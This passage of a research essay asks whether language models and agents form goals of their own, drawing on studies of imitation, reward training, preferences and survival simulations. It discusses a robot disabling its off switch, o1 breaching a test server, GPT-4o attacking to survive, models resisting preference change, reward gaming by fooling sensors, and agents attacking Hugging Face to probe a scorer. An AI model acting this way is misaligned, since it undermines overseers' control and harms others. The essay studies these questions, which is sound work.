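without the sentence:     0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1    = 0.50
P(wants light | sentence) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05)     ≈ 0.94
with the sentence:        0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1  ≈ 0.85
```

If a runtime connects the word "press" to a real switch, this predictor will now usually turn on the lamp. Its behaviour follows the goal of a character it has inferred, not a U that someone gave it, and only for as long as the text keeps that character likely. Adding a sentence about a migraine could reverse the behaviour. For this reason, Andreas did not claim that a language model as a whole has one set of goals. Its training text comes from many people who wanted incompatible things, and at any moment it models the writer of the current passage.

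Imitation is the best case for the knowledge-first view, because learning to predict produces something like goal pursuit, though in a weak form. A light-seeking system that applied the choice rule would press the switch every time, but the predictor presses it 85 per cent of the time because it copies people's mistakes along with their aims.

Mistakes also add up over a long task. A system with a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error at each step would complete 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. People recover from many of their errors, but an imitator's errors may put it in situations that the people it learned from never faced. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb list this compounding of errors among the known weaknesses of learning from recorded behaviour, and note that further training in which the model acts can reduce it.

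### Training on success

Reinforcement learning trains the model further by making the steps in its better attempts at a task more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely.

Suppose an engineer gives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is lit. Pressing the switch yields an average reward of 0.9 and leaving it alone yields 0.1, so each round of training pushes the probability of pressing up from 0.85 towards 1. The trained system then behaves like the light-seeking one. If the engineer had rewarded darkness instead, training would have pushed the probability towards 0 in the same model, with the same knowledge of switches.

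A model stops receiving reward when training ends. It gets no points for helping a customer fix a program, and only the changes that reward made to its network remain. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that this alone doesn't make the trained system seek reward. Our lamp system might have acquired a general tendency to produce light, or only a habit of pressing that switch. To find out which, someone would have to disable the switch and see whether the system uses another source of light, such as a box of matches left nearby.

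Training on success also weakens the influence of human example. A model that imitates people will mostly do a task as people do, but one rewarded for results may find a way nobody intended. For example, if a sensor measures whether the lamp is lit, the model could shine a torch at the sensor instead of lighting the lamp. Sainburg and Weinreb warn that strong pressure to achieve measured outcomes can lead agents to exploit gaps in the reward or in the runtime's checks. They also warn that the agents' reasoning may become harder for people to follow as the habits learned from text fade.

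### Whether training for success makes a system persistent

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect its goal from change. He wrote that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions.

His reasoning follows from the choice rule. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of hours a lamp is lit during a ten-hour night. There is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will shut it down after two hours, and the lamp would then stay off. The robot could disable its off switch, but this would take the first hour, during which the lamp would be off.

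```
leave the off switch alone:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2  =  6 hours of light
disable it:                                         9 hours of light
```

The robot does better by disabling the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. The same calculation could apply to a robot with a quite different ten-hour job. But if U counts only the hours of light that the owner still wants, disabling the switch yields an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 hours, and the robot should leave the switch alone. Omohundro showed what a maximiser with certain kinds of long-range goal would do, but not that a language model would become one.

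Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to supply that step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that hard problems contain obstacles no one foresaw, so a system that can solve many of them needs a general tendency to keep looking for ways around obstacles. Training strengthens whatever produces success, so it will strengthen this tendency whether or not the developers intend it. In their view, a system that behaves this way wants things in the sense that matters, just as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. They add that its goals will probably differ from what the developers trained it for, much as evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring and produced people who like ice cream.

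One example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start because of a fault in the test. Although nobody had trained it for that fault, o1 scanned the network, found that it could reach the software managing the servers, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text.

The example supports the claim about persistence within a task. It gives less support to persistence beyond one, because everything o1 did served its assignment. Training on success could produce a system that works doggedly until it passes a check and then stops. Developers can also reward stopping or asking for permission, although they can only correct behaviour they notice. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that as tasks grow from minutes to months, the difference between finishing an assignment and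 having a lasting goal shrinks. That seems right about planning and resource use, but a month-long assignment still comes from someone else and still ends.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different objection, using decision theory to test the claim about common subgoals. Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open and preserve its present desires. Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. This result depends on picking desires at random, but developers train systems on tasks that people find useful, and money and computing power help with a great many of those.

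Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models pursue goals that no one assigned. The theoretical argument makes it plausible that training for success strengthens functional agency, but it does not establish how far the resulting goals extend.

### A predictor inside an engineered controller

The runtime of a finished product combines instructions, imitated habits and trained tendencies. Sainburg and Weinreb argue that adding control to a predictor in this way reverses the biological order, in which prediction evolved to improve existing control. A person's plans still act through spinal and brainstem loops that keep the body upright and breathing.

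They think the reversal works because human text already records the products of control, such as how to apply for a permit or what to do when a program crashes. A model trained on that text doesn't have to rediscover these procedures, and it learns them as words and code, which a runtime can carry out.

Sainburg and Weinreb call the boundary between the learned model and the runtime the "Cartesian cut". Suppose an agent is downloading a file from an unreliable website, and the runtime allows three attempts. On the last attempt, it might be wise to try another site. But the limit is set in the runtime's code, so the model can take it into account only if the runtime writes it into the prompt. In an animal, fatigue and hunger affect decisions continuously, without having to be put into words.

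The split between the model and its runtime makes such agents easy to build and inspect, because developers can log every request the model makes and block any they don't want. It also makes them fragile, because small changes in how the runtime formats a prompt or stores memory can change what the agent does, even when the task stays the same. A model can therefore look less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it. People can't fully trust the model's written reasoning either, because it may be plausible without matching the computation behind the model's choice.

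Whether to call the whole system an agent depends partly on where its goal is located. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that real agency requires goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning to be inside the system, and that many products sold as agents only automate tasks. An assistant whose goal is in the prompt and whose stopping rule is in the runtime does not meet that standard. The standard is stricter than the one for functional agency, which the model and its runtime can have together, wherever the parts are located. It is looser than the one for organismic agency, because a program could meet it without maintaining itself.

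The boundary between the model and the runtime isn't fixed. Sainburg and Weinreb observe that reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use moves control into the model. A model that has practised thousands of downloads may learn when to give up, so the runtime's limit matters less. They expect this shift to continue, and it is the most direct way that systems now on sale could meet the stricter standard. The shift also affects safety, because developers can choose designs ranging from tightly bounded services to fully integrated agents.

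### Language models first, or experience first?

Before this recipe existed, researchers tried to build agents without a language model. In 2013 DeepMind trained neural networks to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, and games were a main focus of the field for several years. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI early on and later led AI at Tesla, worked on a project called Universe, in which agents used a mouse and keyboard to operate web pages. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called these efforts a misstep. An agent that clicks at random almost never gets a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. He thought developers needed a language model first, because it gives the agent useful internal representations of what is on the page.

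Suppose booking a train ticket takes 20 steps, and one of ten possible actions is right at each step.

```
choosing at random:              0.1^20 = 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000,000
right 80% of the time at a step: 0.8^20 ≈ 1 in 87
```

An agent that succeeds once in 87 attempts can start to improve immediately, but no amount of computing makes random clicking practical. Some problems can be learned from scratch. AlphaZero learned chess this way because it played against itself, so one side won every game that wasn't drawn, however badly both played. An agent learning to book a ticket has no equally matched opponents to play against.

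Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that the language model is the wrong place to start. He accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a language model has no real goal because predicting the next word doesn't change the world. He concluded that no output can be right or wrong without a goal. Since prior knowledge is supposed to be a first guess about what is right, he thinks a language model can't even supply a useful starting point for later learning. Dung, who credits such a model with the goal of accurate text prediction, would reject Sutton's claim that it has no real goal.

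That conclusion doesn't follow, because a guess can be useful for a goal that someone adopts later, as when someone who read about chess out of curiosity decides to enter a tournament. In the train-ticket example, the language model's choices count as better or worse once an engineer defines success, and guesses that are right 80 per cent of the time are then very good prior knowledge. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he held that mathematics is a special case because working out the consequences of known rules differs from learning how the physical world behaves.

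His other argument is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that AI methods built on human knowledge had repeatedly lost to methods that made better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start a system with human knowledge and then have it learn from experience, but that in practice they become attached to the knowledge and get overtaken. This is a forecast based on past cases, and it could still prove right about language models.

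Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a newborn zebra runs within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. Evolution built that ability in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which he called a "crappy" but practical substitute. Patel objected that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy replied that a model picks up both facts and general procedures for learning from whatever is in its prompt during pretraining. He would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts, because he thinks relying on remembered text makes agents worse in unfamiliar situations.

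Sutton's example is the squirrel, which learns about its world without going to school. He argued that even a child who copies a word has to find out by trial and error which tongue movements produce it. This is convincing for motor skills, and it fits Held's experiments with prisms, but it is less convincing for the knowledge that distinguishes people from squirrels. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for any individual to work out alone, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed, but regarded such copying as a thin layer on top of trial and error.

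### What learning from experience would involve

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Their rewards would depend on what happens in the world. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, but an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. An agent that learns only from the expert can't discover a good recipe that the expert would wrongly reject.

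Silver and Sutton propose that the user give such an agent a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network translate it into measurable signals, such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the translation over time. So here too the U comes from a person. These agents would learn more from their own actions than today's do, but they would not have goals of their own in the organismic sense. On this point the two camps are closer than their argument over whether agency or intelligence comes first suggests.

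Sutton and Karpathy also disagree less about whether human knowledge or experience comes first than they seem to in Sutton's interview. Silver and Sutton allow that the move to experience may have begun within language models. Their leading example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then produced about a hundred million formal proofs by trial and error and reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof followed Karpathy's order, human knowledge first and experience second, even though far more of the proofs came from experience.

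By 2026 the emphasis of Sutton's criticism had shifted to the fact that a network's weights stop changing once a model is in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, argued that the world is too large for any system to learn in advance, so an agent must keep adapting to the part it encounters. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining.

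Updating a network after each new experience tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed said that companies such as Cursor, which makes programming software, avoid this by pooling data from many users before each update, but that pooling can't teach a model something specific to one person. He and Sutton propose to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new random units that the network can learn to use. Javed doubts that anyone could add this to an existing language model, because the network has to learn the speeds along with everything else, so in practice he and Sutton would still train a new model from scratch.

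Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported in April that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) described the company as still pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The funding means the company will test this approach at scale, but it isn't evidence that the approach works.

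### How the agents of 2026 bear on the dispute

Karpathy also told Patel in October 2025 that agents did not yet work well enough to replace an employee and that fixing them would take about a decade. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about programming, writing in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported his impression that they had crossed a threshold of coherence. This is one expert's experience, but measurements of long tasks also suggest that agents have improved.

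METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take to complete each one. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

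The newer figure needs care. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its collection has too few tasks that long. The hours are also human working time, not the time for which the agent runs. And success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents' results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each further hour of task length. If so, a horizon of 16 hours would imply:

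```
chance of success on a task of t hours = 0.5^(t / 16)

80% success:  tasks of about 5 hours
99% success:  tasks of about 14 minutes
```

METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and usually with a program that can score the result. Much real work, such as a vague assignment for a difficult client, has neither, so the horizon doesn't measure it.

Even so, these results are strong evidence against the claim that a language model is a useless starting point for an agent. The systems with the longest horizons all began as text predictors, and they now pursue assigned goals through many steps and setbacks, which is a fairly advanced form of functional agency. Karpathy's order has clearly worked better as engineering advice since 2013 than learning from scratch. But the comparison is uneven, because companies have spent far more on language models and nobody has yet given Silver's approach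 a comparable test on open-ended work.

The results don't show that prediction alone was enough either, because developers trained all these models further by reinforcement learning. The models' abilities therefore come from a mixture of human experience and their own.

Sutton and Javed's complaint about fixed weights also still applies, because an agent can complete a 16-hour task without any lasting change to its network. The agent can use what it learned in the next task only if the runtime saved notes. Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, but who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

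## Whether capable language models form goals of their own

If the knowledge-first view is right, a system that knows enough should begin to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Researchers can look for such goals in trained language models without deciding whether those goals would be the model's own in the organismic sense. They only need to show functional agency directed at an outcome that neither the developers nor the person who wrote the prompt asked for.

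### What agents do without a task

The most direct experiment is to give an agent no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models from four companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Szeider told each model in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever the model finished a response, the runtime restarted it and passed the response back as a private note to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it could not act on anything else. Each model completed three runs of ten cycles.

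None of the agents sat idle or produced random text. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, worked on an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, added a "negative pheromone" that marks paths to avoid, and wrote a simulation it had no means of running. It then found four bugs by reading its code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini, for example, wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy, while Grok 4 did each of the three once.

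The prompt encouraged what looks like spontaneous goal-setting here. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was following instructions. The prompt also described the model's cycles and memories and little else, which made its own situation an obvious topic. The consistency between runs is also less impressive than it seems, because Szeider used settings that make a model pick the most likely next word nearly every time. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation of what the agents did.

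No agent tried to keep running after its session or asked for more abilities. This is weak evidence against the idea that capable systems generally want to persist, because nothing threatened the agents and they had almost no way to resist.

A further test shows that a model's description of itself can be unreliable. Szeider asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). He also had each model take over the others' conversations, so that it read another model's history as its own. Grok gave itself an average of 1.0 after its own runs and 9.3 after taking over from Claude Sonnet 4. If a model's reports of its experience can change this much with the preceding text, its reports of what it wants may too.

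### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how language model agents behave when they can die. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source supplied 50. An agent could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that an agent without energy dies, but never told them to stay alive.

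In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, although it was running out too.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete an assigned task. They told the agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent in four models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

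Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" that the models acquired from training on human text. Their own results make this doubtful. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. They read this as a sign that GPT-4o had taken the original situation seriously. But the new sentence didn't change the energy, the neighbour or the consequences of starving. If GPT-4o had a general goal of keeping its agent alive, it should have pursued that goal in a game as well.

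The samples are also small. All the attack percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each combination, so GPT-4o's rate apparently fell from five attacks in six to one in six. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time, according to a standard statistical test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text is inconsistent with its table about which wording led to the attacks.

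The refusals to cross the poison have a simpler explanation than a concern for survival. An agent that wants only the treasure has no reason to enter a zone where it expects to die before reaching the treasure. The models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so they may have died on the way. To test for a concern for survival separately, the experiment would need a poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

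The behaviour also did not grow steadily with capability, although the knowledge-first view suggests it should. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Some of the strongest models were among the most task-focused agents in the poison experiment.

### Why a text predictor can behave as if it were hungry

People need food and usually want to go on living, and their writing reflects this. A story about two starving sailors in a lifeboat is likely to continue with one of them sharing the last of the food or attacking the other. A prompt that gives an agent a falling energy level and a neighbour with something to steal sets up a similar scene. Masumori and Ikegami also listed the agent's parent and descendants in their prompt and asked the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model could continue this scene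 convincingly without having any tendency to preserve itself in other situations.

When a character dies in the simulation, the language model behind it is unaffected, and in the two-agent trials the same model apparently played both attacker and victim. The attacks therefore can't show that a model protects its own existence, though functional agency remains possible.

Training text alone can't explain why GPT-4o attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared, because companies train their models on much the same public writing. The difference more likely comes from how each company trained its model to behave as an assistant. Masumori and Ikegami credit pretraining, but they didn't test a model that had only been pretrained, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of assistant training.

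Imitation and goal pursuit can also overlap. A model that copied a survivor's behaviour in one scene would have learned a role. If it kept acting to survive in games, office software and unfamiliar simulations, however the prompt described them, it would have a survival goal in the functional sense, even though it first learned the behaviour from stories. Defenders of the knowledge-first view could then cite this as a goal that arose from knowledge. Defenders of the agency-first view could reply that living people had supplied the goal along with the training text. The experiments can settle only whether any model behaves this consistently.

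### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

The strongest evidence for the knowledge-first view comes from a study of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Then they checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking.

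Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency:

```
P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the model's answers well, its preferences are incoherent.

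One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

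Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences, as Omohundro's argument about goal protection predicts. But larger models tended to give lower rankings than smaller models did to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mainly by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models that scored higher had more coherent preferences, roughly as the knowledge-first view predicts. But knowledge can produce a coherent ranking without a goal. A model with accurate knowledge of geography will rank mountains by height without cycles, but that doesn't show that it wants them to be high. Similarly, a knowledgeable model might consistently rank outcomes by how a typical person, or a typical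 AI character, would judge them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' rankings resembled one another more, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data cause this.

They also trained simple classifiers to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This shows that the model represents something that matches its answers, but not that the representation drives what the model does on other tasks, because a model that only predicts other people's preferences would have to represent those preferences too.

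Newer models give similarly coherent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices on religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Greater size did not bring greater coherence, at least on these topics. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6 per cent, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4 per cent.

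### How far the preferences depend on the question

In the original prompt, models had to compare two "observations about the state of the world", which is ambiguous. An outcome in which ten people survive an illness could mean that they would otherwise have died, or only that the model has been told about them. When one critic reworded the outcomes to say that the people would otherwise die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Some of the shocking trade-offs may therefore have come from how the model interpreted the wording.

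Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of the two options and averaged the answers, which removes any bias towards "A". But averaging can also hide a pattern. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that their method treats the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. If a model prefers one outcome when it works as a medical assistant and the other when it writes advertisements, its choices aren't random, and no single ranking describes them.

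Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised similar doubts about surveys of cultural values in language models. They tested whether the values these surveys find belong to the models or to the survey design, and concluded that the surveys have serious limitations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices about risk fitted a stable utility function within limits, but that their preferences changed with how the options were presented. The paper adds that a model can reason well and still reveal no stable preference.

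People are also sensitive to wording, so some instability doesn't prove that models lack preferences, but it does limit how much we can infer from a ranking. Someone who orders different desserts from two menus may still want dessert, but we can't predict their choice from one menu by seeing what they ordered from the other.

### Choices with consequences

Because people can state a preference without having to act on it, economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which they infer from people's choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applied this distinction to models that had to choose actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from the models' choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between utilities and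 behaviour, although it found the stated rankings coherent.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing for unassigned goals. It gave 20 models from ten providers a choice of tasks and made them carry out the ones they chose. All 20 showed similar preferences, both among questions and among tasks from people's jobs. The paper calls many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them.

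This is better evidence than a ranking of imaginary outcomes, because the choice determines what the model does next. But the models might have similar preferences either because any sufficiently capable model would develop them, which would favour the knowledge-first view, or because all 20 learned them from similar text and similar training as assistants. Choosing one task over another is also a modest kind of goal. To support the knowledge-first view, a model would have to keep seeking its preferred work when assigned something else, or give up something to get it.

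### Using one's abilities for an assigned goal

Before looking for goals that nobody assigned, it helps to know how firmly models pursue the ones they are given. A poor result may only mean that a model lacks the ability, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

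```
                     actual score − score from random choices
goal-directedness = ----------------------------------------------
                     score with full use of the model's abilities
                          − score from random choices
```

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model could reach 18 if it measured as well as it can, and it actually reaches 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. To find out how well each model could measure, Everitt and his co-authors gave it a separate task that involved only measuring, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

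All eight models tested, the newest from early 2025, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

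The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues made a tower collapse and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. But models that were better at the component skills were not consistently more goal-directed. This counts against a simple version of the knowledge-first view, in which greater ability automatically brings firmer pursuit of goals.

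Everitt and colleagues point out that models may also have stopped measuring because developers had trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Those models would have been balancing the user's goal against one from their training. The experiment measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish weak pursuit of that goal from steady pursuit of another.

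These models are now old, and the long tasks that agents complete in 2026 suggest that newer models pursue assigned goals more persistently. But a follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected its agent's behaviour. The agent did cope when the researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first.

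### Do stronger models fail in a consistent direction?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail through consistent pursuit of something unintended or through plain inconsistency. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

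```
error            = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The following systems are trying to produce the number 10:

| System | Answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
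| Erratic | 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| More accurate, still erratic | 9 or 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

As the last row shows, a system can be more accurate than a consistently wrong one and still have more incoherent errors.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

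The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently on easy questions and less coherently on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the models larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

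The idea for this work goes back to a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the co-authors. He asked one group to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group to rank them by how coherently they behave. Within each category, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group considered more intelligent. These rankings are impressions, though, and people may notice more contradictions in a government or a famous scientist than in a worm because they know more about what the government or scientist has done, and because a worm has fewer ways to behave inconsistently.

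Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, but the two sets of results are compatible because a model can give consistent answers to short questions about its preferences and still act inconsistently over a hundred steps. For the knowledge-first view, the long task matters more because it tests what the model can bring about, not just its answers about preferences.

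However, this method can miss a consistent unintended goal. Suppose a model always tries to finish quickly, as Everitt's models may have done. It will skip steps and guess, and its guesses will differ between attempts. Its errors will look like variance when measured against the correct answer, even though the model is pursuing the same goal every time. Researchers would have to measure the time it saves to detect that goal.

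Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks in which they believe the measured objective matched the intended one. They warn that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, so their results provide little evidence about systems that learn to exploit a faulty reward.

### What the Hugging Face attack suggests about motives

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

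On that reading, the agents' aim came largely from the task, since they were trying to get a passing score. They pursued it in a way nobody had authorised, but METR's finding gives no sign that they were seeking survival or freedom for its own sake. Training is a plausible source of their willingness to go so far, because training on success rewards passing a check, but METR's finding doesn't establish this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions for future investigators include whether such behaviour traces back to particular reinforcement learning runs.

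The episode is also evidence against expecting long tasks to end mostly in disorder. Hundreds of agents worked towards a shared goal over several days. This looks more like reward exploitation, which Hägele and colleagues had set aside, than like the industrial accidents they described.

### How to tell an imitated goal from a maintained one

An experimenter could start by changing the wording but keeping the situation the same. In the Sugarscape world, "energy" could become "credit" and "die" could become "leave the grid". If an agent is maintaining its place in the simulation, it should act much the same way under every description it understands. GPT-4o has already done badly on one version of this test, although its behaviour changed little when Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording.

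A system that really values something should usually prefer more of it to less, so its choices should depend on the amounts described as well as the wording. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) rewrites many of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in seven versions, from the weakest to the strongest form of whatever makes the outcome attractive. By the same reasoning, an agent in the simulation that protects itself should respond more strongly to a 90 per cent risk of death than to a 10 per cent risk.

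A second kind of test measures how much the agent values survival. The experimenter could offer it a reward, such as treasure, for accepting a risk of removal, and raise the offer until it agrees. If the agent requires about the same reward in a game, a business simulation and a programming task, a common goal explains its choices better than a separate role in each setting. An agent with that goal should also look for another way to survive when someone blocks its usual one.

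A capable imitator might still pass this test, because people in stories also make sacrifices to stay alive. The rules could therefore make survival depend on behaviour that differs from what people usually do. Suppose agents disappear when their energy gets too high, and the prompt explains this clearly. An agent that copies the familiar behaviour of hungry creatures will keep collecting food, while one that is trying to survive will avoid it. Even this test would detect only shallow imitation, since a capable imitator could also portray a creature that avoids food to survive.

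To get at deeper imitation, researchers would have to change the training data. They could pretrain two models on the same text, except that one version leaves out stories and discussions about staying alive, avoiding shutdown and fearing death. They could then give copies of both models reinforcement learning on tasks where remaining active helps but earns no reward of its own. The main explanations predict different results for survival-seeking behaviour:

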